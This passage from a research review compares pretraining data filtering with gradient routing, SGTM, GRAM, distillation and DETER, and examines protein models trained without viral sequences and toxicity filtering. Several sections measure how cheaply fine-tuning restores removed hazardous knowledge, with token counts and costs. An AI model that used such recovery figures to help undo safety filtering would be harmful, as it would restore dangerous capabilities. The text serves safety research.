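Rathi and Radford think the model trained with token removal has an easier task than the others. Its training data contained almost no medical words, so it only has to separate unfamiliar text from familiar text. This would also explain the trouble with document filtering, which leaves scattered medical words in the remaining pages, so that medical language is neither new to a model trained on them nor well learned.

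If this explanation is right, the model should be able to recognise medicine as a whole but not tell its branches apart. A further test on 61-million-parameter models supports this. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to distinguish papers on neurology from those on infectious disease. Token-filtered models were about as good as the baseline at separating either field from non-medical text, but much worse than both the baseline and the document-filtered model at separating the two fields from each other. A developer could therefore teach a token-filtered model to refuse everything in the forget domain, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about enhancing a virus while answering questions about vaccines if the filter had removed text on both topics.

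## Alternatives measured against filtering: SGTM, GRAM and DETER

A developer who filters has to find nearly all the unwanted text before training starts, and gets only one model from the training run. Several groups have looked for methods that avoid one or both problems, and they usually pretrained filtered models as the standard to match. Their papers therefore include controlled filtering experiments on subjects from children's stories to nuclear physics.

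### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, each batch of text can change every weight in the network. The gradient is the list of small changes that would make the model predict that batch better. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that text on a chosen subject alters only a chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Gradient Routing*, using a 28-million-parameter model and a corpus of simple children's stories. Their forget domain was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the corpus. As a "gold standard", they retrained the same model from scratch without those stories. They then fine-tuned each model on 64 of the tree stories to measure how much of the lost ability came back.

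When every tree story had a label, the filtered model resisted fine-tuning best. RMU, the unlearning method published with WMDP, at first raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did, but fine-tuning undid most of its effect. When Cloud and colleagues hid some of the labels, the filter left the unlabelled tree stories in the corpus. Gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict tree stories than filtering did with the same labels, but it also made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

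A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, used 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After the deletion and some retraining on data that included two of WMDP's hazardous biology papers, the model's loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on other such papers, but only 0.032 higher on general web text. Cloud and colleagues report no filtered model of that size, so the 0.182 increase can't be compared with the effect of filtering.

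### Copying a filtered model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether a model that answers like a filtered one also lacks the same knowledge.

They pretrained a baseline with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a filtered model on the English alone. The filtered model therefore trained for half as long, so the two aren't a matched pair in the usual sense. Then they trained two students to copy the filtered model until their outputs almost matched its outputs. One student started from the baseline's weights and the other from random weights.

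When both students were trained further on Korean, the one that started from the baseline's weights learned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the filtered model. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the forget domain, gave the same result.

This supports O'Brien and colleagues' interpretation of slow relearning in Deep Ignorance as a sign that knowledge is absent and not just hidden. The two students gave nearly the same answers before the Korean training, but only one had weights from a model that had once learned Korean. That student learned Korean faster, so it must have kept something that its answers didn't show.

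A developer with no filtered model to copy can distil an unlearned model into a fresh network instead. In some of Lee and colleagues' tests, the student relearned almost as slowly as the filtered model. A version that takes less compute partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, this matched filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. However, the data in these tests is easy to filter. A program can tell Korean from English almost without error, but no classifier separates hazardous biology from ordinary biology that well.

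### Wikipedia without biology

Shilov and colleagues tested filtering in a more realistic setting by training models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, which came to 3.7 billion tokens. They labelled each article with the topic that Wikipedia's classification service scored highest out of 64. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7 percent of the tokens.

Of the two filters, the weak one removed only the biology articles. The strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because those are the most likely to contain some biology.

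The researchers compared these filters with selective gradient masking (SGTM), a variant of gradient routing. During training, biology articles can change only a reserved part of each layer, at most about 3 percent of it. The researchers set that part to zero after training.

To make the losses easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues converted them into a compute penalty. This is the share of the baseline's training compute that an unfiltered model could do without and still predict the text as well as the filtered model does. It converts directly into the slowdown used elsewhere:

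compute slowdown = 1 / (1 − compute penalty)

These are the penalties in percent. A negative number means that the model did better than the baseline.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10 | −15 | 5 |

On biology, the slowdown is 20 for the weak filter and 25 for the strict one. If compute grows with the square of model size, both filtered models predict biology text about as well as an unfiltered model with 50 to 60 million parameters. These figures lie between measured points, because Shilov and colleagues trained baselines with 34 and 64 million parameters, so they are better supported than the slowdown of 7,000 that Rathi and Radford estimated for token removal.

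The strict filter, which removed three more subjects, raised the biology penalty by only one point, part of which may be rounding, but it raised the penalty on those three subjects from 7 to 67 percent. Most of what the model knew about biology evidently came from articles that were mainly about biology.

Assuming the same of weapons text would be risky. Encyclopedia articles keep to one subject much better than web pages do. Shilov and colleagues also removed biology as a whole, but a developer worried about weapons wants to remove only a small, poorly marked part of it. Jerry Wei reported that at Anthropic, filters limited to text directly about weapons had relatively small effects.

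The 7 percent penalty under the weak filter is a real loss of skill in the neighbouring sciences. The filter kept every article on medicine and chemistry, and its model trained on slightly more of them than the baseline did, because they partly replaced the removed biology articles. The model still predicted them worse than the baseline did, so some of the baseline's skill in medicine and chemistry must have come from biology articles.

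The gains on general subjects are harder to explain fully. Removing biology gave the weak filter's model only about 4 percent more text on other subjects, yet its gain is equivalent to 10 percent more compute. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so this gain may correspond to a difference in loss of only about half a percent, some of which could be chance.

Before measuring any of these losses, Shilov and colleagues adjusted every model, including the filtered ones, by learning one correction for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary from both biology and other text. Without this step, a model trained on text that rarely included the word "phylum" would assign it a tiny probability, and a few such words could raise the average loss sharply. The correction accounts for roughly how common each word is but not for what it means, so the 95 percent penalty reflects more than unfamiliar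 vocabulary.

Fine-tuning on an equal mixture of biology and other articles brought every model's biology loss down to the baseline's. This took 13 million tokens of biology text for a model treated with RMU, 85 million for the weak filter, and 92 million each for the strict filter and SGTM. The baseline's corpus contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need more than half that amount to reverse either filter or SGTM.

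SGTM left the model slightly worse at everything, which also slows relearning. This, rather than deeper removal, probably explains its small lead over the weak filter in this test. When Shilov and colleagues started instead from an earlier checkpoint of the weak filter's model with the same general loss as SGTM, the two models took about the same number of steps to relearn.

They repeated the main comparison with military articles as the forget domain and history, biography and transport as the neighbouring domains. The pattern was much the same, which is some evidence that it isn't specific to biology.

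### Four subjects at seven sizes

Roland and colleagues, mostly from the company AE Studio and working with Anthropic, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to let a developer give different users access to different subjects without pretraining a filtered model for each. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small module to every layer and steers what the model learns about that subject mainly into those modules. The developer can then switch each subject's modules on or off, so one training run with four subjects gives 16 possible models.

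For comparison, the researchers pretrained five models with 800 million parameters each. One filtered model trained only on a core corpus of 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. Each of the other four trained on the core corpus and one sensitive subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 percent of the total.

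They measured performance with the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training compute that the baseline needed to predict a text as well as the filtered model did. The exact values appear in an online summary by Roland and colleagues. Averaged over the five filtered models, the ratio was 0.992 on core text and 0.530 on the removed subjects, so filtering hardly reduced general ability. On the subject that a model kept, the ratio was only 0.824. Removing three subjects apparently made the models worse at the fourth, but the size of that effect is uncertain because the margin of error is 0.085.

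A ratio of 0.530 indicates a much weaker effect than in the Wikipedia experiment, where the filtered models predicted biology no better than a baseline with a twentieth of the compute. The measures differ slightly, but that can hardly explain a tenfold gap. A more likely reason is that a lot of related text stayed in the corpus. Roland and colleagues removed a collection of virology papers, but they don't describe searching the 13 billion tokens of web pages for virology. Even the baseline had few specialist papers to learn from, so both it and the filtered models probably learned much of their virology from those pages.

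The results for individual subjects fit this explanation. For a filtered model to which Roland and colleagues later added virology, the ratio was 0.723 on cybersecurity, 0.601 on nuclear physics and 0.103 on Lisp. They had also removed Lisp from the code in the core corpus, and little else in the core resembles it, while cybersecurity papers share a lot with ordinary code and papers on computing.

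Their smallest experiment is a simpler example of this. They trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories and removed four of 48 topics. The filtered model's ratio was 0.637 on stories about deadlines but 0.899 on stories about bygone eras, because stories set long ago share most of their content with other stories. In one sample, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house before dawn. The baseline continued with a spaceship and an alien, while the filtered model, which was trained without stories about aliens, produced a dancing broomstick and a small robot.

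Roland and colleagues also trained one filtered model at each of seven sizes, increasing the training text in proportion to model size. All seven models kept virology and lost the other three subjects. The last column gives the ratio on the lost subjects after fine-tuning on half a million tokens of each.

| Parameters | Core text | Virology (kept) | Removed subjects | Removed subjects, after fine-tuning |
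|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.665 | 1.051 |
| 100 million | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.581 | 0.945 |
| 200 million | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.540 | 0.787 |
| 400 million | 0.937 | 0.885 | 0.500 | 0.661 |
| 800 million | 0.991 | 0.907 | 0.491 | 0.579 |
| 2 billion | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.427 | 0.474 |
| 5 billion | 0.977 | 1.006 | 0.419 | 0.449 |

The ratio on the removed subjects falls with each increase in model size, while core text stays close to the baseline. The figures for the two largest sizes come from single runs. The fall is an average for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Roland and colleagues write in their blog post that larger models fall further behind on virology, but these filtered models kept virology. They don't give figures for each subject at each size, and a steep fall in one of the three could account for much of the trend. They also point out that the ratio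 is relative to a baseline that improves with size. In absolute terms, the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

The last column needs even more careful reading, because the fine-tuning text stayed at half a million tokens per subject while the corpus grew about a hundredfold. That was about a fifth of the text the baseline had seen on each subject for the smallest model, and about a five-hundredth for the largest. Half a million tokens achieve less as the models grow, but Roland and colleagues didn't increase the amount until the models recovered, so the results don't show how much text an attacker would need at each size. The researchers expect anyone with much more text or compute to achieve partial recovery.

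GRAM came close to matching filtering on the removed subjects. At 800 million parameters, its average ratio with the modules off was 0.543 before fine-tuning and 0.630 after, compared with 0.530 and 0.578 for the filtered models. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted text, had a lower ratio of 0.459 before fine-tuning but 0.906 after.

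All these figures measure how well the models predict text. Roland and colleagues didn't test the models on exam questions or tasks, or train any of them to follow instructions. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

### Adding a subject back to a filtered model

One comparison in the GRAM paper is relevant to O'Brien's proposal to pretrain a single filtered model and then train a copy on the removed subject for trusted users. Roland and colleagues pretrained a model on the core corpus alone, froze its weights, and then trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each of the four subjects. The whole procedure used no more compute than the baseline.

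With one adapter switched on, the model's average ratio on the adapter's subject was 0.979, almost level with the baseline. With the adapter off, the model was as weak on the removed subjects as the fully filtered models. It also did better on the added subject than filtered models that had trained on that subject from the start, which scored 0.824. Core performance was slightly lower, at 0.947.

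This is encouraging for O'Brien's proposal, but each subject here had only 40 million tokens of text, which suits a small adapter. The sciences close to weapons research have far more text. The losses also don't show whether a model that learns a subject late can reason about it as well as one trained on it throughout.

Adapters worked less well in combination. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four at once, the ratio fell from 0.951 to 0.780 on virology and from 0.948 to 0.761 on core text. With all four GRAM modules on, the ratio stayed at 0.948 on virology and 0.902 on core text. A company that wanted to give a customer access to several restricted subjects at once would therefore have some reason to prefer GRAM, or would have to train an adapter for each combination.

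### When the filter misses documents

Gradient routing and its successors have their clearest advantage over filtering when the labels are incomplete. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues built a corpus in which they knew the right label for every document. They had a Claude model translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish, and trained models with 64 million parameters on both languages, with Spanish as the forget domain. They put some of the Spanish stories in the unlabelled text, as if a classifier had missed them.

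Even a few missed stories noticeably weakened the filter. The Spanish half of the corpus had 718 million tokens, so a filter that catches 99 percent lets through about 7 million, enough for a small model to learn a good deal of simple Spanish. Misses probably matter less in Deep Ignorance, whose keyword list missed about 2 percent of hazardous documents in tests. The stories reuse a small vocabulary, so any sample of them teaches most of it. Hazardous biology consists of many separate facts, some of which appear in only a few papers, and a random 1 percent of the papers would leave out most of those rarer facts.

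SGTM was much less sensitive to missed documents. When a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the SGTM model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, more than 99 percent of the missed text added nothing to the final model's Spanish. Shilov and colleagues found a likely reason in the model's weight updates. Once the labelled stories have taught the reserved part of the network some Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories also mostly change that part, which the researchers later delete.

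The SGTM experiments also varied how often the simulated classifier missed Spanish stories and how often it flagged English ones by mistake. SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story. Filtering left the model better at English at most of the error rates tested. The choice between them therefore depends on how complete a developer's labels are and how much general performance the developer is willing to give up.

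Roland and colleagues ran a harsher version with real scientific text. They hid half of the labels from models with 400 million parameters, and the filtered model trained on the unlabelled documents as ordinary core text. Its ratio on the four sensitive subjects was 0.85, and GRAM's was 0.60. The fully labelled filter in the table above had a ratio of 0.50 at this size, though on three subjects instead of four. Filtering out half of the documents therefore had only about a third of the effect of filtering out all of them.

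Fine-tuning the half-filtered model on another half a million tokens per subject did not change its score. Pretraining had already included about 10 million tokens on each subject, so the attacker's text added almost nothing new, and the unchanged score is not evidence of resistance.

In both experiments, the missing labels were chosen at random, much like the labels that Rathi and Radford flipped. Gradient routing might work less well with a classifier that consistently misses one kind of document, because the reserved part of the network would have learned from other kinds of documents. Roland and colleagues list this among their questions for future work.

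### Filtering with active suppression

Unlike GRAM and SGTM, which are alternatives to filtering, DETER adds to it. Glarou and Jaggi, who also ran the earlier comparison of document and token filtering, pretrained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages. They ranked the pages by medical content and removed the most medical ones, which made up 20 percent of the tokens. In DETER, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed pages, so that the model became worse at predicting them.

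The results for filtering alone are useful because Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on the text of each question's correct answer rather than relying on exam scores. The table gives the change from the unfiltered baseline, and positive numbers mean worse performance. The last column gives how many million tokens of PubMed text it took to bring the model's loss on such text down to the baseline's.

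| Model | General web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | PubMed tokens to recover (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, 113 million parameters | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 0.13 |
| Filter, 224 million | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 0.12 |
| Filter, 521 million | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 0.12 |
| Filter, 1.03 billion | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
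| Filter and suppression, 1.03 billion | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

Filtering made the models clearly worse at biology. At every size, loss on biology questions rose by between a quarter and just over a third as much as loss on medical ones. Each model was pretrained only once, but the changes on general questions, from −0.10 to +0.03, give a rough estimate of the noise, and the biology changes are well outside that range. The tests in Deep Ignorance and at Anthropic were too small to detect a modest decline in biology. The decline may also be larger here than in those experiments, because a filter that removes a fifth of the corpus is bound to remove a lot of biology.

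Suppression more than tripled the medical effect in the largest model and added comparatively little damage elsewhere, raising loss by a further 0.15 on biology questions and 0.13 on general questions. It also increased the number of tokens needed to retrain the model 20-fold by the PubMed measure, from about 0.10 million to 2.09 million. When Glarou and Jaggi instead applied RMU, an unlearning method used after pretraining, to the filtered model, recovery took only 0.15 million tokens.

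Still, 2.09 million tokens is very little, about 0.01 percent of the pretraining text. It is also far less than the 85 million tokens that undid the weak filter on Wikipedia, but the two groups used different subjects and fine-tuning text, so the figures are weak evidence of which model was harder to retrain.

DETER's results also depended on whether recovery was measured on PubMed text or medical questions. On PubMed text, suppression took nine times as many tokens to undo as token removal at the largest model size. Glarou and Jaggi then tested medical questions after continuing to fine-tune their two largest sizes until the PubMed text amounted to 0.08 percent of the pretraining tokens. The suppressed models were still worse at the questions than the filtered ones, but no worse than models trained with token removal. Most of suppression's apparent advantage over token removal had therefore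 disappeared on the questions, which are closer to what an attacker would care about.

Suppression doesn't replace document filtering. In models with 113 million parameters, suppression made retraining harder even on an unfiltered corpus, but adding the filter gave much better results at the same general loss. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that the filter matters more as models grow, because a large model might have room to learn medicine from ordinary training and still respond to the suppression steps.

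Suppression also makes a classifier's mistakes more harmful. When a filter wrongly removes a harmless page, the model doesn't learn from it, but if the page is also used as a suppression text, training pushes the model away from its content. Glarou and Jaggi limited this risk by suppressing only the most medical pages, which made up 5 percent of the corpus and a quarter of what they removed. They didn't test how the results change with a worse classifier.

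## Protein models trained without viral sequences

The filters described so far removed text about a subject. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, tested filtering on biological data itself. They trained protein language models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

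### What a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. During training, developers hide some letters in each string, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. Evolution tends to remove changes that stop a protein from working, so a model that predicts the letters well has learned something about which changes leave a protein working.

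Protein models are trained on protein sequences rather than English text. A text model trained on virology papers learns facts that a person could also look up, but a protein model learns statistical patterns across millions of sequences, and those patterns may not be written down anywhere.

Viral proteins are also much easier to identify than dangerous text, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from, while a text filter must classify a document by its wording. The experiment therefore comes close to testing how well filtering can work when the labels are good.

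Developers already rely on this kind of filter. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and the makers of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. The AI Security Institute's post *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. A 2026 commentary, *The time window before biological AI spreads*, reports that the exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions on human viruses. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on viral genomes, but they had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability they had restored.

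The question also matters for chatbots. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) found that the latest Claude models can predict the next amino acid even in little-studied proteins.

### The nested filters

Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models, and a public collection of about 50 million sequences. They built four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones remove.

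| Filter | What it removes | Share of sequences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Human viruses | Virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Eukaryote viruses | Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| All viruses | Every viral protein | 0.88% |
| All viruses and relatives | Also non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones | 4.77% |

The widest filter also removed proteins from other organisms that resemble viral ones, because a model might learn about viral proteins from them. More than four fifths of the sequences it removed were not viral.

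The team trained 23 models, all for the same number of steps. They cover every combination of model size and corpus except the two narrowest filters at 3 billion parameters. Each combination had only one run, as in Deep Ignorance.

### The three measures

For protein models, loss measures how well the model predicts amino acid sequences. The researchers hid one amino acid at a time and measured the probability the model gave to the correct one. They report the loss in nats, the unit used when loss is computed with natural logarithms. A model that gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would have a loss of about 3 nats.

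The test of mutation effects is closer to practical use. Laboratories make many versions of a protein, each with one or a few amino acids changed, and measure how well each version works. The model ranks the same mutations by the probability it assigns to the new amino acids relative to the original ones. The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They used 217 sets of laboratory measurements, called assays, 31 of them on viral proteins.

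Protein models usually do worse on viral assays than on others, and not only because they have seen fewer viruses. In *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models*, Vieira, Lin and Wilke (2026) trained predictors on 74 sets of measurements and traced most of the difference to the measurements themselves. In many viral sets, the choice of replacement amino acid at a given position makes little difference, so a model has little to predict. When they kept only the positions where the choice did make a difference, the gap between viral and other proteins almost vanished. Comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same viral assays is therefore safer than comparing viral scores with non-viral ones.

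The last measure concerns a protein's folded shape. When a protein chain folds, amino acids that are far apart in the chain can end up touching. Maiwald and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these contacts from a model's internal activity, then measured the share of its most confident predictions that were correct. They tested it on 1,403 viral protein chains and the same number of non-viral chains of similar length.

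### What the filtered models lost

The table shows how the viral results changed relative to the unfiltered baseline of the same size. A rise in loss or a fall in correlation means a worse result.

| Parameters | Viral sequence loss, all viruses removed (nats) | Further rise when relatives are removed too (nats) | Viral mutation effects, all viruses removed (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.0005 | +0.001 |
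| 35 million | +0.019 | +0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | +0.0121 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | +0.0362 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | +0.0855 | −0.124 |

The largest model gave the correct amino acid in a typical viral sequence about 16 percent less probability when all viruses were removed from its training data. Also removing similar proteins from other organisms made the increase in loss 50 percent larger. The largest model had evidently learned something about viruses from these proteins, while the two smallest models had gained almost nothing from them.

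The drop in mutation-effect scores is statistically clear only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. From the smallest model size to the largest, correlation on viral assays rose by 0.196 for the baseline and by 0.071, or 36 percent as much, for the model trained without viruses. On non-viral assays, it rose by 0.232 for the baseline and 0.231 for the filtered model.

The 36 percent figure is rough, with a 95 percent interval of 13 to 60 percent. That interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, because each model was trained only once. The 36 percent figure also adds little to the last row of the table, because the two models started out level at 8 million parameters. The interval for non-viral assays is much narrower, at 96 to 103 percent.

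Loss on non-viral sequences stayed within 0.008 nats of the baseline at every size. This is better evidence of selective removal than the small science tests in most of the text experiments. But an average over all non-viral proteins can hide a higher loss on the ones that most resemble viral proteins. These make up about 4 percent of the non-viral sequences in the corpus. If their share of the test set is similar, the widest filter could have raised the loss on them by 0.1 nats while raising the average by only 0.004.

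In contact prediction, the model trained without viral sequences lost 1.58 percentage points of precision on viral proteins at 150 million parameters, 1.70 at 650 million and 2.80 at 3 billion. On non-viral proteins, the two larger models improved by 0.73 and 0.60 points. Maiwald and colleagues report very small p-values for all these changes, but their tests account only for variation between proteins, not between training runs. There is no obvious reason why removing less than 1 percent of the corpus should improve predictions for non-viral proteins, so chance differences between runs may produce changes of about 0.7 points. The viral losses are two to four times that size, so they are credible, though their exact sizes are uncertain.

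The team stopped training after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models. The gap in loss on viral sequences between the filtered and unfiltered 650-million-parameter models was still widening when training ended, so longer training would probably have made the filters look more effective.

### One family of viruses

Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounts for about 77.5 percent of the total rise in viral loss at 3 billion parameters when all viruses are removed from the training data. Picornaviridae, the next largest contributor, accounts for less than 7 percent. These shares count only families with at least 20 test sequences.

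Retroviruses supplied 926 of the 5,161 viral test sequences. If they account for roughly the same share of the rise across the whole test, the average rise of 0.173 nats combines about 0.75 nats for retroviruses with 0.05 for all other viruses. On this estimate, the filtered model gave a typical retroviral amino acid less than half the probability that the baseline did, but only about 5 percent less for other viruses. The average may therefore not be close to the rise for any one group of viruses.

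Filtering probably did more damage on retroviruses because the baseline predicted them best. At 3 billion parameters, its loss was 1.05 nats on retroviruses and 1.64 on the next best family. Across 30 groups of viruses, filtering tended to do more damage on the groups that the baseline predicted better. Maiwald and colleagues measured the baseline's loss on one half of each group's sequences and the damage on the other half, because a baseline loss that was low by chance would otherwise make the damage look larger.

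The mix of viruses in the test also raises the average increase in loss. The researchers drew a set number of test sequences from each tier of viruses, so viruses from human-infecting families make up 43 percent of the test but 13 percent of the viral sequences that the filter removed. At 650 million parameters, weighting each tier by its numbers in the corpus would lower the average increase from 0.125 to at most about 0.07 nats. The heavier weight on human-infecting families is reasonable for a safety test, because human viruses matter more than viruses of bacteria, but the resulting average does not represent viral proteins in general.

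The average is a poor guide even to the human viruses on government control lists. At 650 million parameters, loss rose by 0.361 nats on unlisted human-infecting viruses, a group that consists mostly of retroviruses, but by only 0.070 on the listed pathogens and 0.008 on influenza A, which the researchers tested separately.

The losses in predicting mutation effects are somewhat less concentrated. The correlation fell by an average of 0.342 across the six retroviral assays, which account for a little over half of the total drop, and by about 0.07 across the other 25 viral assays. Maiwald and colleagues are confident of a decline only for retroviruses, but some of the other families have only a few assays, so a real loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

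A small decline can mean that the filter failed or that the model had little ability to begin with. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the result here, because ESM-2 models are weaker on viral proteins than other protein models are. The results on retroviruses may be a better guide to how filtering would affect a stronger model, but this is speculative because it assumes that the stronger model would learn the other families in the same way.

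### What it cost to restore the lost performance

Further training on the removed sequences restored the filtered models' average scores to the baseline's at every size. Sequence prediction at 3 billion parameters cost the most to restore, between $47 and $79 in rented computing. The range is wide because the team tested that model at only a few points. Restoring mutation-effect prediction at the same size cost less than $25. Judging by the model's size and training length, pretraining it would have cost roughly $19,000 at the same prices, so an attacker would spend less than half a percent of that.

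Restoring the smaller models cost less, down to a few cents for the two smallest. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, though experiments on text have given conflicting results on how it grows relative to the cost of pretraining.

The further training made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on these proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than filtering had. But the same training closed a gap of about 0.4 nats on the viral proteins that filtering had affected most, so the harm would matter little to an attacker who cares only about viruses.

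Overall, the restored model was hard to distinguish from one trained on unfiltered data, although its scores on some individual assays stayed below the baseline, one of them by 0.136. The researchers then trained both 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements, and the models' scores on new viral assays ended within 0.001 of each other.

Training on harmless data restored much less of the lost ability. In Deep Ignorance, training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' biology scores. In the protein experiment, training the most strictly filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral assays from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its gap to the original baseline. Most of that gain seems to be general skill at the task, because the baseline also improved with the same training. Training both models narrowed the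 gap between them only from 0.116 to 0.091.

The dollar figures exclude the work of finding suitable data, which may be the main obstacle to retraining a filtered text model. This obstacle hardly exists for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their experiments with narrower filters give some support for controlling data. At 650 million parameters, removing some virus families mostly worsened predictions for those families and left predictions for the others largely unchanged, so a model can't easily make up for a missing family by learning from the rest. Withholding data on a virus could therefore keep a model weak on that virus, provided that its close relatives' sequences aren't already in a public database.

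## Filtering toxic text: a different result

Filtering out hazardous biology, medicine or viral proteins made models weaker in the subject removed. Other groups removed text because it was offensive or encouraged harm, such as insults, threats and advice on committing crimes. Their models were less offensive straight after pretraining, but often harder to make safe later.

### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

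Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) reported the earliest of these results in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some on web text filtered for toxicity. To filter the text, they used an automatic tool called Perspective to score how likely each document was to be insulting, obscene or threatening, then removed documents above a chosen score.

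Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter removed 39 percent of the web text and cut a combined measure of toxic output by 52 percent. But after fine-tuning to recognise toxic language, the filtered model scored about 5 percent lower than the unfiltered one. Nearly all of this loss came from a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers, and on two easier collections the loss was 1 or 2 percent. When they instead removed the *least* toxic 8 percent of the text, recognition improved slightly and toxic output rose by 16 percent.

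### Adding text from 4chan

Weaker recognition might matter more once a developer tries to make the model polite, because it has to recognise what it should avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training models with about a billion parameters on cleaned web pages. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions, in steps of 5 percent up to 25 percent, and trained two models on each mixture. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with more toxic text also trained for longer, on up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion.

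The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering finds the direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushes the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. Preference training, done here with a method called DPO, teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent toxic text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on prompts from two collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text.

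| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
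| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model with 4chan text in its pretraining data was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic with any of the treatments. Under steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10 percent of the pretraining text was toxic. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's.

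The steering rows exaggerate the advantage, because medium and strong steering damaged the general ability of the model trained on toxic text more than that of the clean model. It is fairer to compare the former's medium setting with the clean model's strong setting, since their losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the model trained on toxic text is far less toxic on Toxigen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. Preference training gives better evidence, because the two models' losses are almost equal and the gap in toxicity is still large. After fine-tuning on good answers, the model trained on toxic text was only slightly less toxic than the clean one.

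Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result by how networks store concepts. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. If each feature *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

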